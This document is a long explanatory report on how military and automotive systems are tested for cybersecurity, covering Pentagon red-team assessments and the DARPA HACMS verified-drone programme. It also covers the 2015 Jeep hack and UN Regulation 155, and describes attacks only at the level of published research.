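The three rounds also share data, which the instruction encourages so that programmes find faults early and do not pay for the same test twice. For a Navy jamming pod, DOT&E assessed resistance to cyberattack from a supply chain analysis and the results of developmental tests, so the independent evaluators depended on tests that someone else had designed for another purpose. The office now wants to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing.

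### A cooperative search, then an attack

The department divides its cybersecurity testing into six phases, described in a slide presentation by CSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre on cybersecurity. The early phases cover the security requirements, the attack surface and a first cooperative search for vulnerabilities. The last two are part of operational testing.

The fifth phase is a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment. DOT&E (2014) describes it as an open examination of the system to identify all its significant vulnerabilities and the risk that someone could exploit them. The testers read documents, inspect the equipment, interview staff, run automated scans and try passwords. On the driverless truck, they might find that a maintenance laptop still has its factory password and that the truck accepts new routes from any laptop that connects to it.

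The sixth phase is an adversarial assessment, in which a red team attacks while troops carry out a mission. In the truck's case, the red team might get into the laptop and move the delivery point by ten kilometres. The testers would then record whether the ammunition arrived, whether anyone noticed the change and how long the unit took to recover. They can't learn this from the list of flaws found in the fifth phase, because some flaws may be hard to reach and others may have no effect on the mission.

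A real enemy may study a truck for years, but a red team may have only weeks. DOT&E therefore lets the red team in the second test use findings from the first, cooperative test in place of the reconnaissance a real attacker would do. The red team then knows the system better than a newcomer would, which probably makes it more like a well-funded state.

In later guidance, DOT&E (2018) requires representative users and a realistic setting, which may include maintenance staff, network defenders, the help desk and operator training. The Department of Defense (2023) quotes almost the same requirement from Instruction 5000.89. The requirement matters because a system that is secure in a laboratory may be easy to break into in the field, for example if a soldier has written the password on it.

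One weapon that recently went through the process is LRASM, an anti-ship missile that flies to an area by GPS and then uses its own sensors to find its target. DOT&E reports that the Navy fired seven of them at a moving target at sea in March 2025, completed the cooperative assessment in May, and expected the adversarial assessment in the last three months of the year. The results will appear in a classified report.

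Even an adversarial assessment covers only what the red team is allowed to attack. One limitation DOT&E found in fiscal 2025 was that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testing. A missile or truck can therefore pass its assessment when the network that sends its orders has not been tested.

### What is different about testing autonomy

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice, mainly to government teams in the second round of testing. It covers military systems that act in the physical world, including vehicles, aircraft and vessels, but not office software or tools that only advise people.

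The department's main concern is that nobody is in continuous control. An autonomous system must itself go through what military planners call the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act. An attacker can interfere at each step. On the driverless truck:

- **Observe:** a false satellite signal shifts the truck's apparent position.
- **Orient:** a painted board leads its image recognition to identify a wall as open road.
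- **Decide:** a forged message over the data link gives it a new destination.
- **Act:** altered software turns the wheels further than the planner ordered.

A human driver would probably notice the first three within seconds by looking through the windscreen. Without a driver, engineers have to provide that check and testers have to find out whether it works. The department therefore warns that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

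Exploitable vulnerabilities are one of 13 challenges in the guidebook, and several of the others make security testing harder. Requirements are often incomplete or untestable, so a tester may have no agreed standard for how the truck should react to a false signal. Components whose inner workings testers cannot inspect may behave unpredictably in untested situations. The department acknowledges that its measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature, and it plans to revise its advice as better methods appear.

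It recommends adversarial testing, in which testers attack an autonomous system's perception and decision-making as well as its computers. A tester might jam the truck's link halfway through a turn, put up a decoy, or place two harmless obstacles so that the truck reverses into a ditch. Such a test can reveal a dangerous decision even when all the software is running as its programmers intended.

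#### Runtime assurance

Another recommended method, runtime assurance, continues to work after testing ends. Engineers add a simple monitor to the complicated software that drives the vehicle. The monitor checks each intended action, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the action would break a safety limit. Engineers may be able to test the monitor and backup thoroughly, or even prove them correct, when they cannot do so for the main software.

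For example, the truck travels at 15 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. Its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, or 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres. If the monitor checks the road five times a second, the truck can travel another 3 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore apply the brakes if an obstacle is within 25.5 metres and the main software has not already braked.

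This helps security because the monitor doesn't need to recognise an attack. It brakes for an obstacle whether the main software has a bug, has misread a painted board or is under an attacker's control. But it fails if it relies on the same camera as the main software and an attacker has fooled that camera. It also cannot prevent an attacker from sending the truck down a clear road to the wrong place. An attacker who wants to ambush the convoy could trigger the monitor by throwing a box in front of the first truck. Testers therefore have to treat the monitor as part of the attack surface.

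#### Getting data from the supplier

The guidebook also recommends cognitive instrumentation, which records what a system perceived and why it chose an action. If the truck stops, the record could show whether the truck stopped for a child, a shadow or a false radar echo. Testers who can observe only the truck's movements may be unable to tell these apart, and might pass a truck that stopped for the wrong reason.

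The supplier holds most of this information. It may regard its training data, model and internal logs as trade secrets, and the government may have no right to them unless the contract provides one. The department lists data availability among its problems with testing autonomy. An evaluator with full managerial and financial independence can still be limited to black-box testing if the supplier withholds what the evaluator needs. The best time to prevent this is before the Army signs the contract, when the supplier still has a reason to agree to share the information.

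### The rules now in force

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed vehicles with a remote operator. It would not cover an unarmed supply truck unless the truck were fitted with a machine gun that aims itself.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also requires thorough verification and validation of hardware and software, as well as realistic developmental and operational testing. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. After a significant change, developers must retest the weapon to make sure its safety features still work.

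One purpose of the directive is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead a weapon to attack the wrong target. The directive's definition of failure includes cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as ordinary software errors. An update of the directive was pending in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports on related legislation.

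Instruction 5000.89 applies to both weapons and unarmed systems. In its annual report for fiscal 2024, DOT&E introduced a separate Department of Defense instruction for operational testing, 5000.98, with five manuals. They require planning for operational tests to start when the programme does. One of the manuals incorporated and cancelled the 2018 procedures for operational cybersecurity tests.

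The older instruction remains the basis for developmental testing. The department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, cites it as the authority for *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect that February.

### What the testers have found

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a review of the Defense Department's test results from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the weapons under development that the testers examined had vulnerabilities that could endanger a mission. Two testers needed an hour to get into one weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. According to one test report, the developers had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an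 earlier assessment.

These were individual cases that GAO selected, not averages, and GAO did not name the weapons. But they show that finding flaws does not ensure they get fixed, since 19 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test were still there when testers returned. Some programme officials told GAO that they believed their systems were secure and dismissed certain results as unrealistic.

In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that weapons programmes were doing more cybersecurity testing, but that some contracts had no security requirements when the department awarded them. That undermines the first of the three rounds of testing, in which a manufacturer tests against its contract.

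In fiscal 2018, the test office carried out more than 50 cyber assessments and found that the department's red teams lagged behind advanced adversaries, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting. A capable state might therefore have been able to compromise a weapon that had withstood those teams. In January 2025, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that testers still lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for artificial intelligence and cyber warfare.

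In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable, meaning able to withstand the threats they are likely to meet, compared with 40 of 132 (30 per cent) in the previous nine years. The four failures and two partial failures in 2025 were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities.

Twelve systems are too few to prove an improvement. If the true rate had stayed at 30 per cent, a random group of 12 would include six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. The weapons also differ from year to year, so an easier mix could raise the rate. The office considered the testing fully adequate in only 16 of the 26 evaluations where it assessed adequacy.

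The military can also field systems before fully testing them. The Navy flies the MQ-4C, a large surveillance drone, in several software and hardware configurations. DOT&E reports that the Navy had not operationally tested the effectiveness or suitability of five of them. The office also could not determine how well the drone collects electronic signals, its main task, partly because the Navy had not found a reliable way to extract the data.

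### The cut to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he gave officials seven days to notify the staff who would lose their jobs and to end the contracts of support workers. He put the office's senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, then the Navy's deputy for testing, to carry out the director's duties.

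Hegseth's reason was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. In November he made a broader case for speed, arguing that the department should reduce the risk to troops in combat by accepting more risk when it buys weapons. This is a serious argument, because soldiers who wait three years for a tested self-driving truck may have to drive through ambushes themselves in the meantime.

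Counts of the staff before the order vary. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official's count of 82 civilians and 12 military staff. By any of these counts, the order removed most of the civilians.

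Critics replied that the office could not carry out its legal duties with so few people. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials warned of the loss of independent oversight. According to Responsible Statecraft, independent assessments had found that the office's testing did not cause undue delay or expense. If correct, this removes much of the reason for the cut.

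#### Effects by late 2026

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026, but very unevenly. The cyber assessment staff had nine posts, down from ten before the order, while the land warfare staff had five, down from 19. If the driverless truck were on the oversight list, testers might examine its network almost as closely as before, but its performance on a real resupply mission much less closely.

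The remaining officers told GAO that they had more weapons to oversee, some in fields they did not know. They said they particularly lacked expertise in electronic warfare, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This is a serious gap for autonomous systems because an enemy would use jamming and false signals, which are forms of electronic warfare, against them. The end of the support contract also disrupted the officers' access to test data for about two months because a contractor kept the records.

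DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Only part of this was due to the cut, since some programmes had finished testing or ended and the office merged others. But the office also dropped some unfinished programmes. In July 2025 it stopped overseeing operational tests of the Over-the-Horizon missile, and it says it will not assess the missile's effectiveness or cyber survivability. The Navy plans to finish those tests itself in fiscal 2027.

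Faster purchasing routes add to the problem. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition. Its officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some of the tests that the law requires of ordinary programmes, though they did not describe a known case.

GAO found no weapon that had reached troops with a serious flaw because of the cut. That is weak reassurance a year after the order, since weapons take years to develop and test. The officers also worried about flaws going undocumented, and a smaller testing staff will document fewer of them.

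Congress has tried to restore some of the testing office's capacity. In the defence act for 2026 it required the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office points out. Congress also asked the testing office to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and had not reported by May 2026. For 2027 the administration proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft.

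In late July 2026 the department also took 25 years of the office's annual reports off its public website, mainly by removing the links to them. It argued that enemies could use AI to combine unclassified details from the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. The watchdog group POGO found the files still accessible at their old addresses on 17 August and published its own links.

Warren and Norcross say the removal violates the law, which requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the report. The passage they quote does not mention a public website, but they argue that Congress always meant the reports to be public. The department's security argument has some merit, because the reports name weapons that perform badly. However, the office had already put its cyber findings on the surveillance drone and the jamming pod in classified reports, so an enemy reading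 the public ones would learn little about how to break into either.

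## The DARPA helicopter and quadcopter that a red team attacked

Pentagon red teams usually attack a weapon late in its development. In the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which the research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, a red team attacked the vehicles before the builders started work and again after each of three 18-month phases. The builders relied on formal verification, the mathematical proof of a program's properties. The red team's attacks make it possible to compare the builders' results with what skilled attackers managed to do to the same machines.

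Besides ground vehicles, the programme covered a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about ten metres long that can fly itself or carry pilots. The work on these two aircraft cost $18 million and took four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group that supplied the operating-system core. The group's partners were Boeing, the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the software firm Galois and the University of Minnesota.

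### Who attacked, and what they could see

The red team's final report is Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017). Draper, a non-profit engineering company, led the team under its own contract. The security firm Assured Information Security did most of the penetration testing, and Oxford University contributed a tool that checks mathematical models of software. The penetration testers first read the manuals and watched each vehicle work. They then sketched how they would have built it, guessed where engineers short of time might have cut corners, and took apart the hardware and software to check those places.

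*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) sets out a threat model in which the attacker knows everything about the vehicle, including its source code and design, but has no physical access to it. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once, and it assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In each assessment the paper describes, the red team had six weeks with the full source code and documents. Richards managed the programme at DARPA, so the paper is partly the sponsor's account.

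The red team was technically independent, with its own people, methods and tools. Its management and funding were less independent, because DARPA paid both sides and wanted the programme to succeed. The 1993 committee on the space shuttle's software had called a similar arrangement modified IV&V. The builders called the red team "friendly adversaries" and worked with it between assessments.

### The unmodified vehicles

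The red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter itself. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, because the manufacturer had probably cared more about ensuring that somebody could always control the aircraft than about keeping strangers out.

The helicopter did little better. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team compromised it within an hour through configuration and memory errors involving other companies' components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune, according to DARPA's online case study *HACMS*. The attackers moved from the first computer they entered to the one that controlled the flight.

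The builders used these findings to decide what to secure, but the programme ruled some of the vulnerabilities and many aspects of communications security out of scope.

### What the builders proved

In the first phase, the builders rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a programming language that Galois designed to make certain mistakes impossible. The result had about 80,000 lines of what the programme called high-assurance code. Fisher and colleagues list three properties that the builders proved for the whole system:

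- **Memory safety.** In an unsafe program, an attacker can send a message longer than the space reserved for it, so that the excess overwrites neighbouring memory and perhaps plants new instructions there. A memory-safe program never writes outside the reserved space.
- **Rejection of bad messages.** The quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or fails authentication. If a stranger forges a "return home" command without the key, nothing happens.
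- **Response to good messages.** Any authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller. Without this property, a quadcopter that ignored everybody would count as secure.

In the second phase, the builders added unverified software, because real aircraft always contain some. They isolated it from the rest with seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what memory and devices each program may use. A microkernel contains only the parts of a kernel that must have full privileges.

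Under seL4, a program can use only the resources it has explicit permission to use. The builders ran the quadcopter's camera software on ordinary Linux in its own partition. This partition had permission to use the camera and the Wi-Fi, and the only data it could pass to the rest of the mission computer were the outlines of objects the camera had detected. An attacker who took over the camera software would gain only those permissions.

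This protection depends on the kernel enforcing its own rules, which the developers of seL4 proved it does. They wrote a precise specification of the kernel's behaviour and a proof, which a computer can check, that the C code follows it. Further proofs show that the specification keeps partitions from altering each other's data or reading it without permission, and that the compiled program matches the C code.

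The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and its proof has about 480,000 lines. The developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel and another 11 proving it correct. At that rate, the 87,000 lines of the Little Bird's original mission software would take about 96 person-years to prove. Other verified programs have needed less work per line, but the builders preferred to verify a small core and confine the rest because proofs take so much work.

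### Attacks on the hardened vehicles

After the first phase, the red team spent six weeks trying to disrupt the quadcopter by radio and failed to break in. The quadcopter could not yet do everything the original could, and about a fifth of its satellite-guided route-following was missing.

In the second, harder assessment, the red team attacked both aircraft remotely and also received administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if it had already broken into the camera software. It could run any program there, but Fisher and colleagues report that it could neither get out of the partition nor disturb the flight. When it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight, it destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying.

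A staged demonstration in April 2017 showed why the partition matters. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the air team's final report, describes two flights. On an insecure version of the quadcopter, the attacker entered through the Wi-Fi, escaped from the camera software's partition and found the keys that protected the radio link. The attacker replaced the keys, locking out the operator, and landed the aircraft in "hostile territory". On the secure version, the attacker saw only blank memory where the keys had been in the insecure version. The attacker then started a program that copied itself until Linux crashed, and the operator restarted Linux by radio within seconds.

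The Little Bird's final flight, on 9 February 2017, included two attacks. For the first, the red team built a small device that posed as a USB keyboard and repeatedly ordered the camera to fold away. This worked on the original software, but on the hardened helicopter the malicious program stayed in the partition that recorded data. For the second, Boeing altered the camera software to give a false target outside the permitted area. A geofence, a monitor that keeps an aircraft within set boundaries, made the helicopter circle instead of crossing the boundary.

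DARPA's statement that its team was confident enough to risk the lives of two test pilots is hard to reconcile with the builders' account. According to Rockwell Collins, a safety pilot could override the automatic system at any time, which kept the flight safe whatever the new software did. The engineers also left out a new component that detected whether the helicopter was on the ground, because they thought demonstrating an attack on it near the ground was needlessly risky. Both attacks in the final flight were planned in advance. The flight showed that the defences worked in a real helicopter, but the search for unknown weaknesses took place in the six-week assessments.

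The comparison with the original vehicles doesn't show how much formal verification added. The original quadcopter's radio link was unencrypted, so ordinary encryption might have stopped the first hijacking without any proofs. DARPA would have needed to compare the verified quadcopter with one that good engineers had secured by conventional means. The partition test is better evidence for the proofs, because the attackers started with a foothold and the kernel had to contain them.

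### What the proofs left out

Proofs about software cannot prevent jamming. The builders could only specify what the aircraft should do after losing contact, and the third property above applies only to messages that arrive.

They also assumed that an authorised operator may send any command. Cofer and colleagues explain that a military operator might have a good reason to crash a drone, so the software should not block the command. An attacker who takes over the ground station, or a disgruntled employee there, can therefore destroy the aircraft with commands that pass every check.

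In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), Amorim, Taylor and colleagues examine this gap on drones that use the MAVLink protocol. In one example, the attacker tells a drone to open its parachute while it is still climbing. The ArduPilot autopilot's documentation forbids this, but the software did not check whether the drone was climbing. In another, the attacker changes flight settings within their permitted ranges. When two other settings were high, a pitch rate of 221 degrees per second crashed a drone running the PX4 autopilot, although PX4 let operators raise the limit to 1,800. Amorim and colleagues propose keeping seL4's partitions and adding a monitor that checks whether each command is safe at that moment, which is a form of runtime assurance.

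Physical attacks were mostly out of scope, though the USB device in the final flight was an exception. Attacks that exploit hardware faults were excluded altogether. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells so rapidly that the contents of neighbouring cells change. Even a kernel with correct code can fail if the memory does not hold its values.

The proofs for the software that the programme had secured had some gaps. Rockwell Collins acknowledges that nobody had yet finished proving that Ivory's compiler always produces memory-safe code. The Little Bird's mission computer used an Intel processor, and in 2017 the proof of seL4's C code for 64-bit Intel processors still rested on unproved assumptions. DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition was therefore too strong for the helicopter. It was more accurate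 for the quadcopter, whose mission computer used an ARM processor, for which the developers had proved the C code correct.

Device drivers, the programs that operate individual pieces of hardware, were another weak point. Their behaviour depends on hardware that manufacturers often describe inaccurately. In the second phase, a faulty communication driver could make the quadcopter fail under heavy load. The fault appeared only when the builders loaded the complete software onto the aircraft. Diagnosing and fixing it took at least a person-month of work, and they finished only two weeks before their demonstration. They still needed ordinary testing alongside their proofs to find such faults.

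### Two accounts of the result

DARPA's case study states, "To this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked." Draper Laboratory credits the builders with an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack, but adds that "vulnerabilities in these systems remained at the end of the program".

Draper puts the remaining problems into three groups. In the first, the specification was wrong, which is a failure of validation rather than verification. The red team got one of the air vehicles to violate its geofence. It also found a way to make a ground vehicle hit obstacles, because the software poorly modeled how quickly the vehicle could slow down.

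In the second group, the red team found critical vulnerabilities in the final vehicles' communications that corresponded to nearly all the critical weaknesses it had found in the original vehicles. In the third, engineers who were not experts had misunderstood what the verification tools guaranteed and believed that their systems had protections they lacked.

The red team also reported that it found no memory errors, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it examined in the last phase.

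Much of the disagreement comes from differences in scope. Both accounts can be true if "hacked" means that an attacker broke through the verified software or escaped from a partition. The programme had excluded many communications problems from the start, so DARPA may not count them. Draper also assessed ground vehicles, and some of its findings may not apply to the helicopter or the quadcopter. Cofer and colleagues are more careful than DARPA, writing that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered portions of either aircraft.

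The communications findings and the proof that the quadcopter rejects unauthenticated messages can both be true, as an example from Cofer and colleagues shows. To argue that an aircraft obeys only genuine commands, they need to show that the encryption is sound and that every command passes through the decryption component before it takes effect. Their tools could check the second point from the design. Draper notes that no HACMS tool was claimed to provide proven cryptographic protection, so an attacker who defeated the cryptography would not have disproved any claim made for the tools.

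The red team had found a simpler example in an early version of the quadcopter's communication software. The software accepted replayed commands, which carried valid authentication because the operator had sent the originals. People found this flaw while preparing a mathematical model of the software, and the team then showed that its automatic tools could find it too.

Even with these distinctions, DARPA's sentence is misleading as a description of a whole vehicle. A remote attacker reaches a drone through its radio link, and an operator can lose the drone through a flaw in that link even if the kernel is sound. The geofence violation is also hard to dismiss, because the builders had presented the geofence as one of the final phase's security features. Cofer and colleagues quote the favourable part of the red team's conclusion but omit the next paragraph, which covers what still needed securing.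 Anyone who relied only on the builders' or the sponsor's accounts would therefore miss the findings most useful to a buyer.

### What a failed attack proves

Suppose that testers make 60 independent attempts on a system, choosing each at random from the same set of possible attacks, and that none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that all 60 fail is (1 − *p*)^60. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run at least 5 per cent of the time is

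*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The testers can then state, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 4.9 per cent of such random attempts would succeed. By the same reasoning, a claim of fewer than one accident per million hours requires three million accident-free hours.

Suppose a command contains a number with about 4.3 billion possible values, exactly one of which crashes the drone. Sixty random trials would have roughly one chance in 72 million of hitting that value. The testers would report their limit of 4.9 per cent, which would be correct for random inputs because the true rate is far lower. But an attacker who finds the value by reading the source code can use it to crash any drone of the same model, every time.

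The calculation does not apply to such an attacker because attackers do not choose at random. A red team's attempts are also not independent, because the testers learn from each one and have the same blind spots throughout.

A red team's failure to find an exploitable flaw is evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger if the team is more skilled. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a system contains such a flaw, and that the team would find it 80 per cent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a flaw exists falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 per cent. A team that would find the flaw only 30 per cent of the time and finds nothing lowers the chance to about 41 per cent.

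The first HACMS assessments are the best guide to the red team's skill. The team broke into both original aircraft, so incompetence cannot explain its later failures, and by then it also knew the vehicles better. However, the builders had used its findings to remove the easier flaws, and any that remained were probably harder to find. The team's success against the old software therefore does not guarantee that it would do as well against the new software.

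In August 2021, DARPA invited a larger group of attackers, participants at the hacker convention DEF CON, to attack the quadcopter. None succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The organisers had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, and its camera software was still open to attack. The participants had more varied skills than a single contractor, but the convention lasted only days, and they did not have to show how hard they had tried.

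A proof of memory safety, by contrast, covers all 4.3 billion values in the example, including any that would overflow the memory. It would not rule out a value that made the drone dive into the ground while correctly following its instructions.

### Spreading the methods

The quadcopter's autopilot software is free to use, but Amorim and colleagues note that few people have adopted it. DARPA has applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and in 2025 it began a wider effort to bring them into military systems. Daigle (2025) reports in *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* that more than 300 people from government, industry and universities attended a meeting on the subject.

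DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* argues that proving that software does what it should, and does not do what it should not, "implies someone cannot hack it". The red team's final report is a good reason to doubt this, because the geofence failed due to a faulty specification. DARPA acknowledges practical drawbacks, including the expertise some of the methods require and tools that are less polished than ordinary ones.

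In its Capstone programme, DARPA is working with each military service and NASA to try the methods on systems already in use. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. According to MilitarySpot, a red team will test the drone again after engineers modify its software.

The agency also announced an accelerator for companies that make verification tools, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025). To receive money, a toolmaker has to find a defence contractor as a partner and a military system that would benefit from the tools. In *Resilient Software Systems (RSS) Accelerator* (2025), DARPA offers to fund a red team's assessment of that system and then the application of the tools, the same order as in HACMS.

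Builders of new drones are starting with isolation. In another DARPA programme, Collins Aerospace (2025) demonstrated drone mission software on seL4 with a Linux virtual machine, and described this as a basis for applying more formal methods later. Until then, seL4 can stop an intruder in the Linux virtual machine from reaching other partitions, but it cannot protect the other software in that virtual machine.

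## Connected cars: from the 2015 Jeep attack to government approval

DARPA's builders isolated a quadcopter's camera software so that an attacker who took over that software could not reach the flight controls. Many cars of the same period had no effective barrier between the entertainment system and the brakes. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its cellular connection, and Fiat Chrysler, the car's maker, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The European Union and many countries outside it have since made protection from cyberattack a condition of type approval.

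### From the cellular unit to the driving controls

A typical car of the time had between 30 and 100 small computers, according to Fisher and colleagues. Software controlled the brakes to stop them locking, the accelerator for cruise control and, in some models, the steering for automatic parking. The computers exchange messages over internal networks called CAN. A standard CAN message carries no proof of who sent it, so the brakes' computer cannot distinguish a genuine command from one sent by a hijacked radio.

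Researchers had described this danger years earlier. In 2010 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that anyone who plugged into the diagnostic port under the steering wheel could replace the software on every computer in the car. In 2011 they did the same in four ways without touching the car. They infected a repair shop's diagnostic computer, exploited a bug in the Bluetooth link, and hid an attack in a song that played normally on a PC but took over the car's CD player. They also telephoned the telematics unit, which connects a car to a monitoring centre for services such as emergency help. They needed an average of 128 calls to get past its authentication.

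Miller and Valasek also used the telematics unit, which in the Jeep was part of the entertainment system. They reached it over the cellular network and took over its software. The unit had a path to the car's internal network, so they could then send messages to the computers that controlled the driving.

A reporter from *Wired* magazine was driving the Jeep on a highway during the demonstration. The two researchers adjusted the air conditioning, radio and wipers, then disabled the transmission, which slowed the car to a crawl. *Cloudy View of Auto’s Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) reports that they could also control the steering and brakes.

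Fiat Chrysler must have tested whether the radio and the transmission worked, but a car can pass such tests and still accept commands from an attacker. The company's threat model most likely left out an attacker on the telephone network, or assumed that the entertainment system would stop one. Carmakers also buy many of their computers from different suppliers, and a supplier that tests an entertainment unit on a bench doesn't see how the unit's messages affect the transmission. No US rule required an outsider to look for a path from the telephone network to the transmission before the Jeep went on sale.

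The researchers had warned the company months before the demonstration, and it had released a fix, but owners had to install it themselves or visit a dealer. After *Wired* published the story, Fiat Chrysler announced the recall to install the update. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes the recall as covering vehicles across the United States. Fisher and colleagues saw no fundamentally new security problem in the attack. But unlike the Jeep researchers, Kohno and Savage had not named the car they attacked, because they thought its flaws were common across the industry. Naming the Jeep probably put more pressure on its maker than four years of anonymous evidence had put on the industry.

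### UN Regulation 155, step by step

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the current text of the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. UNECE is the United Nations commission that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules. The regulation divides the work among the manufacturer, a government approval authority and a technical service, which is a testing organisation that acts for the authority.

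To sell a new electric van that customers can unlock with a phone app, a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, meaning its procedures for finding risks, testing vehicles and responding to attacks. The certificate covers the company rather than the van. The procedures must apply from development until the last van of that type is off the road, and must include continual monitoring of vans already sold. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner if the company no longer meets the requirements.

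Under paragraph 7.3.3, the manufacturer must then carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the van itself. This covers the van's parts, how they interact and how they connect to external systems, such as the server behind the app. The manufacturer must consider every threat listed in an annex to the regulation and protect the van against the risks it identifies.

Next, the manufacturer tests those protections. Under paragraph 5.1.3, the authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer did not perform "appropriate and sufficient testing to verify the effectiveness of the security measures". The paragraph does not specify how many tests or which methods are sufficient.

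Finally, the authority or technical service must verify "by means of document checks" that the manufacturer has assessed the risks, recorded its test results and built suitable protections into the design (paragraph 5.1.1). It must also test an actual vehicle, either "itself or in collaboration with the vehicle manufacturer by sampling" (paragraph 5.1.2). The sample should concentrate on risks "assessed as high", though not only on those.

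This test is meant to confirm that the manufacturer "has implemented the cyber security measures they have documented", which is verification in the strict sense. It does not require the open-ended search that a red team would make for attacks the manufacturer missed.

For example, the van's documents list 80 protections, three of which do not work, and the technical service tests ten at random. The probability that it picks none of the faulty ones is

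(70 × 69 × 68) ÷ (80 × 79 × 78) ≈ 0.67

The service would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of missing all three faults. It would do better if the faults were among the high-rated risks it concentrates on. But the manufacturer produces those ratings, so an engineer who wrongly rates the phone app as low-risk also makes an outside test of the app less likely. The sample would also leave out any protection that nobody thought to list.

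The authority can nevertheless keep the product off the market, which NASA's analysts and the Pentagon's test director cannot do. It must also refuse approval if the manufacturer supplies too little information to assess the van, and the manufacturer cannot cite trade secrecy to withhold what the checks require. In IEEE's terms, the authority has strong managerial independence, but its technical independence is weaker because it works largely from the manufacturer's own analysis. Its financial independence is also weaker because manufacturers normally pay for approval.

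Authorities in different countries could interpret such general rules differently, so the regulation requires each authority to show the others its assessment methods before granting its first approval. The others then have 14 days to comment. Italy's transport ministry (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili), for example, set out separate procedures for the company certificate and the vehicle approval in its document *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022).

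### Dates and proposed changes

The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 155*, 2021). In the European Union, it has been binding for new vehicle types since July 2022 (Resillion, *What is UN 155?*) and for all new vehicles since 7 July 2024 (VicOne, *UN R155 compliance*). Great Britain began applying it to new types on 1 June 2026.

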